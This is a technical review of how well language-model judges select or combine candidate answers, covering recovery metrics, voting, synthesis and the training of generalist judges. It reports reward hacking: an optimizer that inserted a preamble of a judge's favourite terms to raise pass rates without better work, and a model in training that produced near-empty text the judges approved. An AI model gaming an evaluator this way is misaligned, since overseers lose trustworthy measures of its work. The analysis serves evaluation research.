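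Four candidates allow six pairwise comparisons, and a rule must combine them. Landesberg first used the pairs already collected, giving each answer credit for the comparisons it won. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% when answers were scored separately on the same 3,741 prompts. But those prompts averaged fewer than two comparisons each, and only one prompt in the benchmark had all six.

A stricter test collected all six comparisons for every prompt, and the advantage disappeared.

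| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the four separate scores. The samples are too small to establish that comparison is worse than separate scoring. In the main benchmark, the recovery estimate from 492 labelled prompts had a margin of error of about six percentage points. Because the margin scales with the inverse square root of the sample size, it would be about 13 points for 100 prompts and 21 for 40, though testing both methods on the same prompts makes the estimated difference between them somewhat more precise. The large gain in best-of-two therefore may not carry over to larger pools.

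### Other judges

The next table gives more detail on the five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
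| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and recovery was close to the within-prompt figure. The last columns show that Claude Sonnet 4 was right slightly more often than GPT-5.2 when it preferred one answer, but it tied more than twice as many pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied slightly fewer pairs than Claude Sonnet 4 but recovered half as much, so its main problem was accuracy. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

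Asking a judge to think step by step before scoring didn't help. On 300 prompts, accuracy fell from 39% to 35%, while the judge used about 45 times as many tokens. The drop is only about 12 prompts, so it is weak evidence that reasoning lowers accuracy.

The candidates in these tests came from different models or instructions, whereas best-of-N selection normally draws them all from one generator. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1-mini judged four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%, compared with 43.6% for the same judge on the mixed pool. With 24 prompts, the margin of error is probably more than 25 percentage points. Lower recovery than on the mixed pool is still plausible, because answers from one generator tend to be more alike.

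### Where the reference scores come from

Landesberg takes the main benchmark's reference scores from an earlier dataset without naming their source. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sets of answers. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, and its judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that cost about one-sixteenth as much. It also reports that GPT-5 couldn't run at temperature 0, the least random setting, but the later paper lists that setting for its GPT-5 judge.

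The judge in the main benchmark was therefore probably GPT-4.1-nano. Two other results in the later paper fit this explanation. In the 40-prompt test, GPT-5 recovered 79.8%, nearly four times the main benchmark's 21.0%. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against scores from GPT-5.2, the overall and within-prompt correlations were 0.49 and 0.29, almost the same as the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27. If the explanation is right, the 21.0% measures how well a small, cheap model reproduces a larger model's preferences and does not measure how well GPT-5 judges.

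If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the direct comparisons from GPT-5, the pairwise test's rise from 21.1% to 61.2% reflects a change of model as well as format. GPT-5 would also have been partly agreeing with itself. This would explain why the gain disappeared in the stricter test, where a single model did both jobs.

Nobody rated these answers by hand, whichever model was the judge. A reference from a language model can overstate a judge's quality if the two have similar preferences, which may partly explain why GPT-5.2 leads the table of five. It can also understate a judge's quality if the judge is right where the reference is wrong.

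Low recovery is not just a product of using one language model to grade another. Landesberg also found it with other kinds of reference, although the amount varied a great deal between tasks. On 512 mathematics problems, where the reference was whether the answer was correct, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, recovery was 49.5% with two candidates.

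### Finding the sound version of a research report

Ties and small differences cause more trouble when the outputs are long. In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) tested judges of research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. They took records of agents' work and had a language model insert one fault into each, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. Two people checked every altered version. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure.

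The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% with a fault in its use of tools and 47.5% with a fault in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so these rates don't mean that the judges did no better than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B, for example, succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

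The researchers then put each original in a set with four to seven faulty versions, and the judge had to score the original above all of them. Success rates fell, most for the long records of agents' steps and less for the final reports. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a judge that ranked everything at random without ties would succeed half the time on a pair but only between an eighth and a fifth of the time on these sets. A success rate on pairs therefore greatly overstates how often a judge will find the best candidate in a pool, but the drop doesn't show that judges make worse individual comparisons when there are more candidates.

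Judges did better when they scored only the step or passage that contained the fault. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. In ordinary use nobody knows where the fault is, so the judge would have to score every step or passage, and the developer would need a rule for combining the scores.

### An optimizer that learned the judge's favourite words

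The judges discussed so far were inaccurate, but nothing was trying to exploit them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which a system did try. An AI agent reviewed contract clauses, and a language-model judge checked whether the agent's explanation of each problem matched a human reviewer's. A second language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the pass rate.

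The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, so after optimization the agent began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

The judge's strictness probably made this easier. In another of Wahi's cases, the agent and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent objected because the contractor couldn't control the outcome, and the reviewer because the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. If many of the original explanations failed for reasons like this, the 23.1% was too low, and adding the expected words was the easiest way to pass.

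The report covers one company's production system, and its figures come from single runs. The test suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each. In a suite of that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases, so the two rates must cover different sets of cases. The exact size of the rise is therefore unreliable, but the preamble still shows what the optimizer had learned.

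Wahi tested two changes to a judge on 54 software repositories. Four rounds of rewriting the scoring rules did not increase how often the judge's score exactly matched the reference score, but making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number of matches from 23 to 28. However, a language model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

### What to measure before using a judge for selection

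As with translation metrics, a judge that ranks whole systems well may still be poor at choosing individual outputs. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, GPT-4.1-nano's uncorrected scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 90.9% of the time. These are probably the same scores that recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain when used to choose answers.

An audit of a judge used for selection should therefore use pools like the ones the judge will face, with the same generator, the same kinds of prompt and the same number of candidates. The pools should include obviously bad answers only if the generator produces them. People or an objective check should rate the candidates, since another language model may share the judge's preferences.

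The main result to report is recovery, along with how often the judge picks the best candidate. Measuring recovery requires rating every candidate, which is a lot of work for large pools. A smaller audit can rate just the judge's pick and one random candidate per prompt. This shows whether selection helps and by how much, but not how much a better judge would improve the results.

The within-prompt correlation and the share of prompts with a tie for the top score help explain a poor result. If ties are common but the judge is usually right when its scores differ, finer scores or direct comparisons may be enough. If it is often wrong even when its scores differ, the developer needs a different judge. Several hundred prompts are needed in either case, since even 500 leave a margin of error of about six percentage points.

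The audit also has to be repeated when the generator or its instructions change. Landesberg and Narayan corrected their judge's scores using ordinary answers. The correction held for three other sets of serious answers but overestimated the quality of the deliberately unhelpful ones by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend rating 50 to 200 outputs from each new system to detect such errors. This check could also have caught Wahi's preamble if the raters had checked whether the agent found the right problems, and not only how it described them.

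## Combining answers instead of picking one

Every method described so far returns one of the candidates, so none can do better than the best candidate. A developer who wants to get past that limit, or who doesn't trust the judge, can try using the candidates together. Majority voting returns the most common answer. In generative selection, a language model reads all the candidates together and picks the best one. In synthesis, a model or a fixed rule builds a new answer from them.

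| Method | What it returns | Can it beat the best candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The most common final answer | No |
| Generative selection | One of the candidates | No |
| Voting on parts of answers | A new combination of parts | Yes |
| Synthesis | A new answer | Yes |

Voting on parts of answers can combine them without using a model for that step. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has a model correct the same text several times and keeps only the edits that recur. Suppose a sentence has three errors and each of three candidates fixes a different pair. Each correction gets two of three votes, so the combined version fixes all three errors, although each candidate fixed only two.

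### Majority voting

With enough samples, a vote returns whatever answer the model gives most often, so the model doesn't have to be right more than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model that is right on 30% of attempts can still win the vote if its mistakes are scattered over many answers. But if it gives the same wrong answer on 40% of attempts, the vote favors that answer, and taking more samples makes the error more certain. On grade-school math, voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

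Shared mistakes also reduce what each extra vote is worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the usual approximation, in which N votes with an average error correlation of ρ count as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3.

Reasoning before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement became weaker evidence of correctness. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model.

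Different models also share mistakes, so a vote among them can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of those models chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that figure overstates the models' combined ability, because 15 independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

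A vote also gives weak models' answers as much weight as strong models' answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested every trio from a set of 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the trio's best member. Combining three different models of similar accuracy worked better than combining three samples from the best one, but only by 2.7 points on average.

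### Training a model to pick

A judge that scores answers separately may miss an error that stands out when two solutions are side by side. Generative selection allows that comparison and can also overrule the majority. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a judge that read all the candidates solved seven more tasks than a majority vote, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). In all seven, the correct answer was in the minority. Letting the judge also write its own answer added only one more task.

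Small models are poor at this unless they are trained for it. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They took 37,000 mathematics problems that the same model solved less than half the time, and sampled between two and 16 solutions for each prompt. At least one solution in each set was correct, but no more than half were. The model compared the solutions, gave the number of its choice, and earned a reward if that solution was correct. They trained a second selector the same way on programming problems.

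The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the 1.7-billion-parameter model generated eight candidates per problem. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B selector, prompted only | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
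| 1.7B selector, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B selector, prompted only | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Oracle selection | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

On mathematics, training brought the small selector close to one nearly five times its size. Its recovery was 80% and 74% on the two AIME contests, 40% on HMMT and 25% on code. But each contest has only 30 problems, so its lead over the majority vote is about half a problem on AIME and more than three problems on HMMT. The training also carried over to a stronger generator. With candidates from an 8-billion-parameter model, the selector reached 56.3% on HMMT, just below the 56.7% for oracle selection.

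The selector trained on code reached only 36.8% on LiveCodeBench. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in its training labels, which came from unit tests that passed some wrong programs and failed some correct ones.

### When a combination can beat the pool

Whether combining answers can beat oracle selection depends on the target metric. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) explain why in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*, using questions from BioASQ, an annual biomedical question-answering competition.

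Suppose the correct answer to a list question is A and C. One system answers A and B, and another answers B and C. Each has found half the correct items, so any judge that picks one of them gets 50% recall. Merging the lists gives A, B and C, with 100% recall. Precision, the share of listed items that are correct, also rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the second system had answered A and D, merging would have left recall at 50% and lowered precision to 1/3.

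Merging answers to a yes/no question can't improve on oracle selection, which already picks a correct answer whenever any system gives one. If every system is wrong, no combination of their answers is right. A model could still overrule them all, but it would then be answering the question afresh.

Galat and Rizoiu merged lists from three systems with a fixed rule that also combined synonyms for the same item. On 83 list questions from the 2025 competition, the merged lists had a recall of 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for the best single system. Their precision was 65.3%, compared with 70.7% for the most precise system. That system also had a higher F1 score (a measure that balances recall and precision), at 65.2% compared with 61.9% for the merged lists. The researchers didn't calculate the recall of an oracle that picks the best list for each question, so the experiment shows a small gain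 in recall over every single system but not over the oracle.

In one test, synthesis by a language model beat the oracle, at least on an automatic metric. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, had Command A translate each English text five times and then write a final version from the five. For German, Russian and Chinese, three of the ten target languages, the final versions scored higher on XCOMET-XL than the best of the five. The oracle had an advantage because its translations were chosen using the same metric. But nobody rated the translations by hand, and neural metrics of this kind can give fluent translations higher scores than faithful ones.

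The same method worked with candidates from five different models. On a set of geography questions, the combined answers were correct 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for best-of-N selection with a reward model and 40.5% for Command A, the model that did the combining, by itself. The candidates therefore contained information that Command A lacked. Results on mathematics were mixed.

### The fixed-system floor

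When the candidates come from different systems, Galat and Rizoiu treat the score of the best single system as a floor that a judge must beat to be useful. Suppose three systems are correct 80%, 60% and 60% of the time. Random choice among them is correct 67% of the time. A judge that improves on this by ten points reaches 77%, which is still worse than always using the first system.

The researchers' own language-model judge, which chose among answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored just below the best fixed system. On questions with a short factual answer, the judge scored 0.672 and the best fixed system scored 0.678, using a metric that gives 1 if the first answer listed is right, 1/2 if the second is, and so on. On summaries, where the metric counts word pairs shared with a reference text, the scores were 0.459 and 0.465. These gaps are too small to show that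 the judge made results worse, especially as the researchers identified the best fixed system from the same test results. But the judge showed no benefit either, and the researchers replaced it.

### Four candidates or a fresh attempt

A model that reads four wrong candidate solutions and then writes a correct one may have combined sound steps from several of them, or it may have solved the problem by itself. To find out whether the candidates help, Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave the same model the problem again without them, using the same settings and output length limit.

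The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters and no special training in combining answers. The test used 60 problems from AIME and HMMT 2025. Farmanfarmaian used the known answers to sort pools of four candidates by how many were correct. "Aggregation" in the table means the model read the four candidates and wrote a new answer.

| Correct candidates | Aggregation | Fresh attempt | Majority vote | Aggregation minus fresh attempt |
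|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% | −12.3 points |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% | +24.2 points |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% | +29.0 points |

The model did better in the control, where it saw no candidates, so the 15.5% in the first row isn't evidence that it built correct solutions out of wrong ones. It may still have sometimes combined useful steps from the candidates. In a constructed test, two wrong candidates each contained one of the two numbers needed for a sum. The model found the sum 76.7% of the time with the candidates and never without them.

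Wrong candidates may lower accuracy by making the model less likely to solve the problem itself. When every candidate was wrong, the model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 in a fresh attempt. On the AIME problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched a candidate's, whereas 37.1% of wrong answers from fresh attempts did so by coincidence. But including solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 points, so the length of the prompt may be part of the cause.

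The voting scores mostly follow from how Farmanfarmaian grouped the pools. If only one candidate is correct, its answer can win only when all four answers differ and the tie-break favours it. If two or more are correct, they lose only through a tie or when the same answer appears in different notations. The 67.2% shows that aggregation can find a correct answer when it is in the minority, but the comparison with 15.6% doesn't show that aggregation is better than voting overall. That depends on how often each kind of pool occurs, and these pools weren't a representative sample.

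The samples are also small. The all-wrong result uses 220 pools from 55 problems, and the two methods differed on only about 20 of those problems. The reported p-value of 0.0118 is what a split of 16 to 4 would give. A split of 15 to 5 would give 0.041, which would have failed the study's corrected threshold. A second run on the same problems showed a similar loss of 11.8 points. The gain with exactly one correct candidate was not statistically significant, and neither was voting's lead over aggregation with two or more correct candidates.

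Training may change these results. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to combine solutions. The model beat both majority voting and selection with a reward model on four sets of contest problems, largely by recovering correct answers that were in the minority.

### How much synthesis is copying

Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons for training a model to select an answer instead of synthesizing one. First, selection requires less checking, because a selector's training candidates need checking only once, while every newly written answer needs a new check. Second, synthesis often reduces to copying one of the candidates, a finding they take from *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

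Qi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read several solutions to a mathematics problem and give a final answer. On the MATH benchmark, it answered 79.2% of problems correctly, including 75.6% on which it repeated a correct answer from one of the solutions. In most of the remaining successes across all their benchmarks, one of the solutions already contained the correct answer, but in a format that the grading program couldn't read.

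This is good evidence about mathematics problems with a single final answer, but weaker evidence about other tasks. The prompt told the model to "identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates", so the model was following instructions when it copied. In Khairi and colleagues' experiments, the combining model also took most of its wording from the candidates, but it drew on several of them. Copying from several candidates can produce a list, translation or long report that is better than any one of them.

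### Where the judgment goes

Synthesis can remove the limit set by the pool, but the combining model must then choose which parts of each candidate to keep, and it can choose wrongly, just as a judge can be wrong about whole answers. Khairi and colleagues found that small models were better at scoring candidates than at combining them. Increasing the combining model from 27 billion to 111 billion parameters raised its win rate, as assessed by another language model, by 5.5 points. A fixed rule for merging lists also relies on a judgment that an item is worth including even if only one system proposed it.

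A bad candidate can also affect a combined answer without being its main source, whereas it harms selection only if the selector picks it. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the final answers stated in wrong solutions with other wrong answers, the combining model became 6.8 points more likely to give those answers. Khairi and colleagues warn that synthesis may be more vulnerable than selection to candidates containing hidden instructions.

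A developer therefore still needs a trustworthy way to measure the final answers. The test should compare the combining model's answers with those from a majority vote (where one is possible), the best fixed system, and a fresh attempt by the combining model.

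## How generalist judge models are built and tested

Developers build generalist judges by training a language model on comparisons from many kinds of task, rather than only giving an existing model a grading prompt. They hope this breadth will make the judge harder to mislead. A judge that is trained on many tasks and must state what a good answer to each prompt requires may rely less on shortcuts such as preferring longer answers.

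This is a hypothesis, and its supporters stress different parts of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, argue that outside mathematics and code, what makes a good answer varies too much for fixed rules, so the judge should write its own criteria. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, attribute judges' failures on unfamiliar prompts to narrow training. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, say that written critiques make judges more robust than scalar reward models, which output only a number. However, a judge can have varied training data without written criteria, or the reverse.

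### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the principles it judges by. Suppose a user asks for a polite refusal of a wedding invitation in under 30 words. The judge might begin with principles such as courtesy, keeping to the word limit and not inventing an excuse. It then critiques each candidate reply against those principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10, whether there is one candidate or many.

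Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues checked whether principles help. They had GPT-4o write some and kept those that led it to the correct verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the untrained base model, Gemma-2-27B, was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with the selected ones. On a set about following precise instructions, all three figures were between 55% and 58%. Selecting principles by the correct verdicts gave them an unfair advantage.

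In the first of two training stages, a model judges each set of answers several times. The researchers discard transcripts with a wrong verdict and sets the model always judges correctly, then fine-tune on the rest. They also collect some transcripts by telling the model which answer is best, but these sometimes skip the analysis.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge writes principles, critiques and scores. It receives a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't directly assess the principles, so training improves them only if better principles lead to more correct verdicts.

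The finished judge can assess the same answers up to 32 times, generating new principles and shuffling the answers each time, and add up each answer's scores. With 32 assessments, the total runs from 32 to 320, which should leave fewer ties than a ten-point scale. A scalar reward model can filter the assessments by predicting whether the principles and critiques in each led to a correct verdict. Only the half rated most likely to be correct then counts towards the total.

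The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks. RewardBench is an older collection of answer pairs, and RMB covers chat quality and safety. PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has one part with human preferences and another with answers that are objectively right or wrong.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
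| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (scalar) | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Scalar model with the same base as DeepSeek-GRM | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With voting and the filter, the 27-billion-parameter judge had a higher average than a scalar model more than ten times its size. With random sampling, voting raised the average from 67.9 for one sample to 70.6 for eight, but only to 71.0 for 32. Voting doesn't help a scalar model, which gives the same answer the same score every time. GPT-4o could also have been sampled repeatedly for voting, but its score in the table comes from earlier published results.

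The third row is the most informative comparison because the researchers trained that scalar model from the same base model and, as far as its format allowed, on the same data. With a single judgment, DeepSeek-GRM scores only 1.3 points higher on average. It scores 11 points higher on RMB but seven points lower on PPE Correctness, the part most like choosing among solutions to mathematics or programming problems. Both models had broad training data, so the comparison shows the effect of written criteria, not breadth. Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

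Other researchers report different results for the two formats. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but judges that write critiques improved much more between 7 and 32 billion. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that judges that write critiques typically beat scalar models with the same base on some reasoning tasks, especially at selecting outputs. So the better format seems to depend on the judge's size and the task.

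### CompassJudger-2

CompassJudger-2, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. To train it, Zhang and colleagues collected public judging data and had a newer model redo the outdated judgments, keeping those that agreed with human labels. They added questions with known answers and pairs of answers in contrasting styles. The judge describes what the user wants, lists each answer's strengths and weaknesses, and reasons from these to a verdict. An extra term in the loss pushes the probability of the correct verdict well above that of the wrong one.

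Across four benchmarks, the small version averaged 72.1 and the large one 73.3, compared with 71.9 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But the small version's lead over DeepSeek-V3 depends on RewardBench, where it scored 91.0 to DeepSeek-V3's 85.2. Zhang and colleagues warn that many models have overfitted to that benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 did better on RMB and on the team's own new benchmark. The correct verdicts on the team's benchmark, though, are the majority views of three language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V3.

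The researchers also tested how sensitive the judges were to their instructions by adding a sentence saying that users prefer detailed answers. On difficult chat comparisons, the accuracy of a rival 32-billion-parameter judge fell by 10.7%, while CompassJudger-2's accuracy changed less. This is evidence that CompassJudger-2 is robust to a new prompt, but the test didn't use answers written or selected to exploit the judge.

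### The cost of mixing tasks

Training on more tasks can make a judge worse at some of them. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning, adding one kind of comparison at a time, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
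| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

The judge trained on all three was better than the untrained model at everything, but 3.8 points worse at mathematics than the judge trained on mathematics alone. The researchers explain this with the usual approximation for one training step of size η, which changes the loss on task e by about

−η (λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩), summed over every other task d

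where g is the gradient of a task's loss and λ is its weight in the mix. The first term is the progress from the task's own data. If another task's gradient points the opposite way, its product with gₑ is negative and cancels part of that progress.

RM-OPD trains a specialist judge for each task, then uses the specialists to train a single new judge. As the new judge writes a critique, the method compares the probability it assigns to each word or word fragment with the probability assigned by the specialist for that task, so the new judge gets feedback on the whole critique instead of a single reward for the verdict. Across eight benchmarks and two base models, RM-OPD raised average accuracy by 4.6% to 5.6% relative to ordinary mixed training. The new judge roughly matched the specialists and sometimes beat them.

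This experiment is close to a controlled test of breadth, since the judges share a base model and a verdict format. It shows that breadth can lower accuracy on a task and that better training can recover much of the loss. But it measures accuracy on fixed pairs, so it can't show whether the broader judge is harder to exploit.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Written criteria protect against shortcuts only if they affect the verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RIGHTDIFF* with a judge that works in four steps. It lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion, and chooses a winner. For example, a factual error would be material, but extra length would not be unless the user had asked for it.

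The judge was first fine-tuned on demonstrations, then trained with reinforcement learning under different rewards. It was evaluated on RewardBench and on *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style. The last column gives the share of verdicts that were correct but not supported by the reference evidence.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reason |
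|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

When the judge was rewarded only for its verdict, its accuracy on RewardBench rose, but the share of unsupported verdicts nearly doubled. The judge was learning shortcuts that worked on RewardBench but failed on RM-Bench. In the last row, the reward is the verdict's score (1 or 0) multiplied by a measure of how well the judge's stated differences and criteria match the reference evidence. The judge can't raise that measure by listing dozens of differences, because the number of claims counted is capped at the number of reference items, and each claim can match only one item.

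A language model supplied the reference evidence. The judge in the last row was trained on nearly the same quantity that the last column measures, which partly explains its 5.1%. This overlap doesn't affect the rise to 21.6%. DeepSeek-GRM's second training stage also rewarded only the outcome, so the principles it states may not reliably show what determines its scores.

RIGHTDIFF averages 81.1 on the two benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o, the best proprietary model in the comparison, which averages 79.6. That version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so the result doesn't show how RIGHTDIFF compares with the leading models of late 2026.

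### What a test on fixed answers leaves out

Most judge benchmarks give the judge two answers and count how often it chooses the better one. *RewardBench 2* makes this harder by offering one correct answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. When it appeared in 2025, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, averaged 79.5% but scored 12 points higher than the scalar model in mathematics.

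The answers in such a test are written before the judge scores them, and nobody has searched for ones that it overrates. The hypothetical reward model from earlier is perfect except that the outputs it ranks in the top 1% are worthless. It orders 98% of random pairs correctly, which would put it at the top of most leaderboards, but when it has to pick the best of 100 candidates, it does worse than a random choice.

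*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many strong language-model judges sometimes approve trivial text that contains no answer, even when they have a correct solution for comparison. Researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce almost nothing but such text. A benchmark made of sincere attempts would probably have missed it. General-purpose training had not prevented the failure. Fine-tuning judges on examples of such text made them more robust, but this addressed a weakness researchers already knew about, which is easier than resisting one that nobody has found.

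Fixed answers can also hide a judge's strengths. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that make explicit checks before deciding, such as running code or looking up facts. Their gains on preference benchmarks were uneven. These benchmarks may not need such checks, since the text of two chatbot answers is often enough to choose between them.

### From benchmark score to best-of-N results

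Even so, benchmark accuracy can predict how well a judge selects from a small pool. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, on seven sets of tasks including mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between a judge's benchmark score and the accuracy of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* also reports that judges with higher scores select better solutions to mathematics and programming problems. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The result is weaker evidence about which of two good judges to use, or about pools much larger than 16.

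Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested selection directly. Their benchmark, JETTS, includes a task in which a judge chooses among ten answers from the same generator, one from greedy decoding and nine sampled at random. They tested ten judges that are themselves language models, with eight generators and eight datasets, and measured

helpfulness = (judge's pick − greedy answer) / (oracle's pick − greedy answer)

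This is stricter than recovery, because the greedy answer is usually better than a random one. Random choice has a helpfulness of −0.193, so recovery is roughly (helpfulness + 0.193) / 1.193. The last column uses this conversion.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best scalar reward model tested | 0.113 | 26% |
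| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |

The two Skywork judges differ by only about four percentage points on the original RewardBench, but the larger one is more than four times as helpful here. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench understates the difference because its pairs come from different generators, so a judge can often pick the better answer from its style. Answers from a single generator offer fewer such clues. The results of Landesberg's small pilot with chatbot answers were consistent with this.

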